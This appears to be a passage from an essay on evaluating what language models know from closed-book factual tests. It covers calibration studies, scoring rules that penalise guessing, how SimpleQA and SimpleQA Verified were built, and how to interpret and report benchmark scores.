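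One can object that the man did believe it without realising, or that nobody knows something they would not rely on. Either way, he differs from a lucky guesser, who would have a one in ten thousand chance of getting two dates right if he chose among a hundred plausible years for each. The evidence for the man's knowledge is that he keeps being right about things that are hard to guess, and his own opinion of his answers hardly affects that evidence. He arguably even had a belief in Fierro and colleagues' sense, since he evidently preferred 1603 to any other year.

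A tester could still use a model's confidence as evidence if the model was usually more confident when it was right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. They wanted the models to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. They had a model answer a question, then asked it whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Without worked examples, these probabilities mostly stayed near 50 percent. They became more accurate when the model saw examples, and also when it saw five of its own answers to the question before judging one of them.

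Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. On new trivia questions, the largest model gave a higher score to a question it could answer than to one it couldn't about 86 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). When it had trained only on trivia and the questions asked for the last word of a passage, this fell to 61 percent. The training may partly have taught it which questions are hard for any model. When the researchers compared two similarly capable models with different pre-training data, each was only somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

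Newer models are not reliably better at stating their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models did worse than a calibrated random baseline. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open models were up to 26 percent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

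Results on other tasks are mixed. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling open mathematical conjectures. About 71 percent of the time, it gave a higher estimate to a conjecture it settled than to one it didn't. But in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested judgements of authors' ages, stated confidence did not predict correctness for five of six frontier models. Neither task required the models to recall facts, so these results are only a rough guide to factual questions. But together with the calibration results, they are a good reason not to fail a right answer because the model sounded unsure.

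### Marking that rewards guessing

Models may sound surer than they should partly because tests reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three tries. They attribute such errors partly to how tests are scored. If a right answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only help, so developers who train models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

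They propose to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability $q$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is more than zero exactly when $q>t$. A threshold of 0.9 costs 9 points per mistake, and one of 0.75 costs 3 (the paper prints 2). The older deduction of $1/(n-1)$ is the same rule with $t=1/n$. It makes a blind guess worth nothing on average, but still rewards a guess by someone who can rule out one option.

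These rules reveal what a model knows only if it can estimate its chances of being right and follows the instruction. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule and warns that the incentive does not give a model an accurate estimate of those chances. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the instruction on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20 percent of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91 percent. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share declined by less than a percentage point.

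These were small models, and larger ones may follow a threshold better. Moon reports that *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested its rule on four frontier models, which abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained. *Check The Scoreboard* found that GPT-5 models rarely abstained when a wrong answer lost points, while Cohere's Command-R+ often did. Comparing these models on such a test would partly measure how willing they are to answer.

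### Keeping hesitant answers

If a tester counts every abstention as ignorance, facts like the ones Radford's man had learned will disappear from the results. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, the final version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of Moon's 500 questions. When Moon told it always to answer, it got 32 percent of those same questions right. Some of these answers were presumably guesses. If it could guess 10 percent of the answers from clues, the correction gives

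$$k=\frac{0.32-0.10}{0.90}\approx 0.24,$$

so it would know about a quarter of the facts that it had declined to give. The 10 percent is only an illustration, and a tester could measure the real rate by asking similar questions about invented or very obscure subjects.

The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) lets the model say "I don't know", then asks in the same reply for its best guess and its confidence in that guess. A tester using such a prompt can report how often the model answers correctly without being pressed, how often it is right only when pressed to guess, and how often the same pressing gives a right answer when the model has only clues to go on. The second rate is evidence of hesitant knowledge only if it is clearly higher than the third.

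For a single fact, the tester should also look at answers that fall short of a majority. Suppose a model, asked ten times when Elizabeth I died, says 1603 three times and gives seven other years once each. It fails Calderon and colleagues' majority rule. But if it had been guessing at random among a hundred plausible years, its most frequent answer would have had only a one in a hundred chance of being right. If its most frequent answer is also right for several other monarchs, luck is a very poor explanation.

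Whether hesitant answers should count in the final score depends on what the score is for. A pharmacist needs an assistant that gives the right dose without being pressed, so a developer testing one should leave out answers it gives only when pressed. Someone checking that a model no longer holds a private address should include them.

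## Reading a closed-book score

Companies publish closed-book scores for readers with very different purposes. Many come from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Faghih and colleagues reworded, or from a shortened version of it. Knowing how the questions were chosen and the answers marked helps in interpreting a score.

### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI had people write the 4,326 questions. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time. For example, a writer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. The writer had to ask which city or which company. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first person's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if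 the two answers agreed.

The writers also looked at four answers from OpenAI's own models, nearly always versions of GPT-4, and dropped the question unless at least one was wrong. One slip was enough to let a question in. If each answer had a 0.9 chance of being right, independently of the others, the question would still have qualified

$$1-0.9^4\approx 34$$

percent of the time. SimpleQA therefore mixes facts that GPT-4 could not produce with facts that it usually got right, and it leaves out the easy ones altogether.

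A benchmark made this way might contain questions that are hard only for GPT-4. Wei and colleagues checked by testing Anthropic's models, which had not been used to select the questions. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 28.9 percent right, compared with 38.2 percent for GPT-4o, so the questions were hard for other models too. But Claude declined 35 percent of the questions and GPT-4o only 1 percent. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude got 44.5 percent right and GPT-4o about 38 percent.

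A third person answered 1,000 of the questions as a final check. After setting aside mistakes by that person and by the marking program, Wei and colleagues found 28 faulty questions, an error rate of about 3 percent. One concerned the year in which the Pacific National Exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but it had shown the car in both 2014 and 2015.

A ChatGPT model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 marked answers and disagreed with two of the marks. They then combine two percentages, the share of all questions that a model gets right and the share of attempted questions that it gets right, into an F-score, which is their harmonic mean. For a model that attempts $a$ of $N$ questions and gets $c$ right,

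$$F=\frac{2c}{N+a}.$$

A guess with probability $q$ of being right adds, on average, $2q$ to the top of this fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises the score whenever $q>F/2$. A model with an F-score of 56 percent therefore gains by guessing whenever its guess has more than a 28 percent chance of being right. Under plain accuracy, a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

### What SimpleQA Verified changed

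Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a single list of dates in a model's training text could have moved its score by almost 3 points. The team removed near-duplicates like these, balanced the topics and types of answer, and dropped or corrected questions on which sources disagreed. They also removed 809 questions because the publishers of the supporting web pages restrict how AI companies use their sites.

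The new answer key is more lenient about numbers. One question asks exactly how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the listed answer is 2,111,578. The old marking rejected a model's answer of 2,111,532, while the new key accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. That is fairer, though a model that knew only that the castle gets about 2.1 million visitors a year could now pass. The new instructions to the marking program also count a reply as not attempted if it lists several possible answers without settling on one, so a model can't get credit by listing guesses.

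Cleaning made the test easier, so Haas and colleagues made it harder again. When choosing between questions, they favoured ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, and at the end they dropped 73 that all three could answer. The 13 models they tested scored about the same on average as before, but GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost between 3.5 and 4.4 points, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. GPT-4o was one of the models used to select the questions, and the two Claude models are close relatives of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was another. Choosing questions that one model fails probably lowers its relatives' scores by a few points too.

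### Scores in late 2026

The best score without search that Haas and colleagues recorded in September 2025 was 55.3 percent, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. By December, Google DeepMind (2025) had reported 72.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs the test itself. Its *SimpleQA Verified* explains that Epoch changed the prompt on 27 August 2026 because models differed so much in how often they declined to answer. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2 percent. The prompt now also tells the model that this is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Among the models Epoch retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent. Epoch retired the older scores, and it reports plain accuracy instead of the F-score.

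The figures below come from three Epoch AI pages, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, *Claude Opus 4.8* and *Claude Opus 4.7*, each of which compares one model with a few others.

| Model | Released | Right without search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all the models that Epoch tracks | | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 47 |
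| An OpenAI model | March 2026 | 46 |

A model can also score well because its training text included the test. Epoch suspects this happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct, and the risk grows as copies of the questions spread.

Another benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, counts wrong answers against a model. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. Claude 4.1 Opus led the first set of models with 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, now leads with 44. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes Astra's improvement to a lower hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to declined ones, among the questions a model doesn't get right. That rate fell from 92 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

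Haas and colleagues found that models with tools such as search already scored nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified in 2025. These scores therefore hardly separate strong models, and they measure how well a model finds and reads a page instead of what its weights hold. A search can also turn up the benchmark's questions and answers, which are public. FACTS, a set of factuality tests from Google, measures search and closed-book performance separately. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 55 percent on the search test and by 35 percent on the closed-book test.

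### Ranking models

A buyer can use an inaccurate score to choose between two models, as long as its faults affect both about equally. A wrong entry in the answer key lowers every model's score by the same point, and an awkwardly worded question is often harder for all of them. The test is also inexpensive, anyone can rerun it, and a gap as wide as the one between 74 and 53 percent is hard to attribute to such faults.

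Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this defence in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and in five rewordings by GPT-4o mini. Most models did worse on the reworded questions. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, 28 models scored lower, five scored about the same and one scored higher.

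The order of the models hardly moved. Lunardi and colleagues ranked the models by their original accuracy and again by their typical accuracy after rewording, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of models that keep their order and $D$ the number that swap. It was above 0.9 on every benchmark. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so, leaving ties aside, no more than about 28 pairs swapped.

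That result is most reassuring about models whose scores are far apart. Average accuracy in the study ran from 24 percent, which is what guessing would give, to 87 percent, and models that widely spread will keep their order even if their scores shift a lot. The top four averaged 87, 86, 85 and 84 percent. Any of them could have changed places without bringing $\tau$ below 0.9, and buyers usually choose among models like these. The study's questions were also all multiple choice, unlike SimpleQA's.

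The fall in accuracy may be partly an artefact of the rewording. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", but one of the benchmarks, HellaSwag, consists of unfinished passages for which the model being tested has to pick the right ending. If the rewording adds an ending, it changes the question. This weakens the claim that the original scores were too high more than it weakens the claim about rankings.

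Sclar and colleagues found that differences in layout can still reverse the order of two models. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) adds that including weak models changes the order of some leaderboards. A plain percentage avoids the second problem, because a model's score does not depend on which other models were tested.

Willingness to answer affects a ranking much more than wording does. In Haas and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5 percent of the questions. Among the 13 models, it ranked second for accuracy on attempted questions, seventh on the F-score and ninth for overall accuracy. Epoch's new prompt removes most of the difference in willingness to answer, so its ranking is a better guide to what models can recall, but it doesn't show which models will express uncertainty.

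Chance also limits how finely a test can rank. On 1,000 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1000}}\approx 1.6\text{ points}.$$

The one-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.7 is therefore no evidence that either recalls more than the other.

### How often a user gets a right answer

A user generally asks a question once, in whatever words come to mind, so average accuracy over many wordings is the right estimate for that user. Faghih and colleagues found this average close to accuracy on the original wording, so the wording of the questions is a minor problem here. But the choice of questions is a serious problem, because both versions of SimpleQA left out questions that were easy for earlier models.

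Suppose, to make up some numbers, that one in ten of a user's questions is as hard as SimpleQA Verified and that a model gets 53 percent of those right and 98 percent of the rest. The user would see right answers

$$0.1\times0.53+0.9\times0.98\approx 93.5$$

percent of the time. If half the questions were that hard, the figure would be 75.5 percent. The same published score is consistent with both, and it does not help anyone to decide which applies.

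The closed-book part of FACTS starts with questions closer to what users ask about. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports that they reflect interest shown by many users and that Wikipedia supports every answer. But its makers kept only questions that models still found hard, so the scores don't measure how often a model answers users' questions correctly either. Estimating that rate requires a random sample of real questions, including easy ones.

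Refusals and wrong answers affect users differently. Someone who gets "I don't know" can look the answer up, while someone who gets a wrong date may print it. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 declines fewer closed-book questions than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score (the difference is within the margin of error). On accuracy alone, Mythos 5.1 would look like an improvement. Epoch's prompt gets models to guess, which makes it suitable for ranking them but not for showing what users would see. Most people who asked Claude Haiku 4.5 such a question in the ordinary way would have got no answer.

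### Claiming that a model knows a named fact

In a hypothetical example, a tester picks 100 facts that each have a sensible reverse question and asks a model about each fact once, in a benchmark's wording. The tester then asks about each fact in other wordings, in reverse, and through questions that require it as a step in an inference.

| Result (invented figures) | Facts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Right when asked once, in the benchmark's wording | 70 |
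| Right in at least one wording | 85 |
| Right in every wording | 55 |
| Right in every wording and in reverse | 40 |
| Right in every wording, in reverse and in an inference | 30 |

The published score would be 70 percent. If a developer says the model knows those 70 facts, listeners who expect it to answer reworded questions correctly will be wrong about 15 of them. Listeners who expect all the behaviour in the table will be wrong about 40, or 57 percent. The score also leaves out 15 facts that the model answered correctly only when the tester used other words. The model therefore answered 85 facts correctly under at least one wording and 55 under every wording, a gap about as wide as those that Faghih and colleagues found on TruthfulQA.

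Another model could score 70, give the same 70 facts however the questions are worded, and still get 66 of them right when the questions are reversed and 60 when it has to use the facts in an inference. The two models would tie on a leaderboard, but a right answer from the second would be much stronger evidence that it knows the fact.

Which row counts as knowledge depends on the definition. By LAMA's rule, the model knows 70 of the facts. If only the relations that belong to the meaning of "know" count, it knows closer to 55. If it must succeed in both directions, as Calderon and colleagues require, it knows about 40. A developer may reasonably choose any of these definitions but has to tell the reader which one.

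Each of the last three rows requires success in the rows above it. A fact that the model can use in an inference but cannot reverse therefore drops out at 40 and is not counted in any later row. The tester should publish a separate total for each relation alongside the running tally, as Schwitzgebel's account of belief as a pattern would suggest.

None of the rows applies to a fact that wasn't on the test. A score of 70 percent means the model has a 70 percent chance of correctly answering a question about, for example, a painter's birthplace only if that question is about as hard as the average test question. For a particular fact, it is nearly always easier to ask the model than to work out whether the question is of average difficulty.

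### What would validate the score

Cronbach and Meehl would ask whether a closed-book score correlates with the other behaviour that knowledge predicts. The correlation can hold across models, so that models with higher scores also reverse more facts. It can also hold across facts within one model, so that the model is more likely to reverse a fact if it answered the direct question correctly. A claim that a model knows a particular fact needs the correlation across facts, which the correlation across models does not guarantee.

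Two more invented models have direct and reverse scores that rise together. One answers 60 of 100 direct questions and 30 reverse questions, and the other answers 80 and 40. But the second model's 40 correct reversals could consist of 32 from the 80 facts it answered directly and 8 from the 20 it missed. The reversal rate would then be 40 percent in both groups, so a right answer to the direct question would not help predict whether the model can reverse that fact.

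Lunardi and colleagues correlated each model's accuracy on a benchmark with the share of questions it answered the same way in all six wordings. For models with 16 billion weights or more, the correlation was 0.79. Some of that correlation follows from arithmetic, since a model that gets 95 percent right in each wording must be right in all six for at least $1-6\times0.05=70$ percent of the questions.

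For smaller models the correlation was −0.51, and the least accurate were often the most consistent, which Lunardi and colleagues find hard to explain. One possible reason is that some of these models always chose the same option number, and so gave the same answer to every wording. In their table of scores, six models were within a point of one another on every benchmark, between 22 and 27 percent, as they would be if each did this.

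Wei and colleagues asked models each question 100 times and found that the more often a model gave its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, how often it gave that answer roughly matched how often the answer was right. Repeated answers to a single wording therefore carry information about whether a model knows a particular fact, except when the model keeps repeating the same guess.

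WikiProfile goes further because it has questions about each fact in both directions, but it has none that use a fact in an inference. SimpleQA's open questions are an advantage, given Elhelo and colleagues' results on formats. A fuller study would take the questions of SimpleQA Verified, add the other relations for each fact, and publish the correlations in both directions.

The tester would have to drop some of those questions. One asks how many games Matija Radović played for Hofstra University's basketball team in the 2017–18 season, and the answer is 25. Nobody could be expected to name him from that number, since a teammate may have played as many. Epoch classifies 22 percent of the answers as dates and 19 percent as numbers, so the tester would have to check whether the reverse question has a single answer for a large part of the benchmark. Where it doesn't, a high score may be good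 evidence of recall and still leave the tester unable to find out whether the model can use the facts in both directions.

### A format for reporting results

Most of the confusion would disappear if a score came with the settings that produced it. The entries here belong to the invented tally.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Facts | 100, chosen before testing, each with one right answer in both directions |
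| Wordings | Eight for each question, including the benchmark's own; two people checked that they mean the same |
| Directions | Direct and reverse, reported separately and together |
| Inference | One question for each fact, asked only after checking that the model knows the other facts it needs |
| Samples | Five for each wording, in new conversations; a pass is at least four right |
| Benchmark score | One sample in the benchmark's wording |
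| Thinking | On, with a second run with thinking off |
| Tools | None |
| Declining | Prompt asks for a best guess; a separate run allows "I don't know" |
| Marking | A language model, with 100 marks checked by hand |
| Guessing rate | Measured on invented subjects with similar names |
| Results | 70 once, 85 in some wording, 55 in every wording, 40 also in reverse, 30 also in an inference |

A tester can report the result for a single fact in one sentence, such as "With thinking off and no tools, the model named Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman in space in at least four of five tries for each of eight wordings, and it was equally reliable when asked what she was the first woman to do; we did not test inference."
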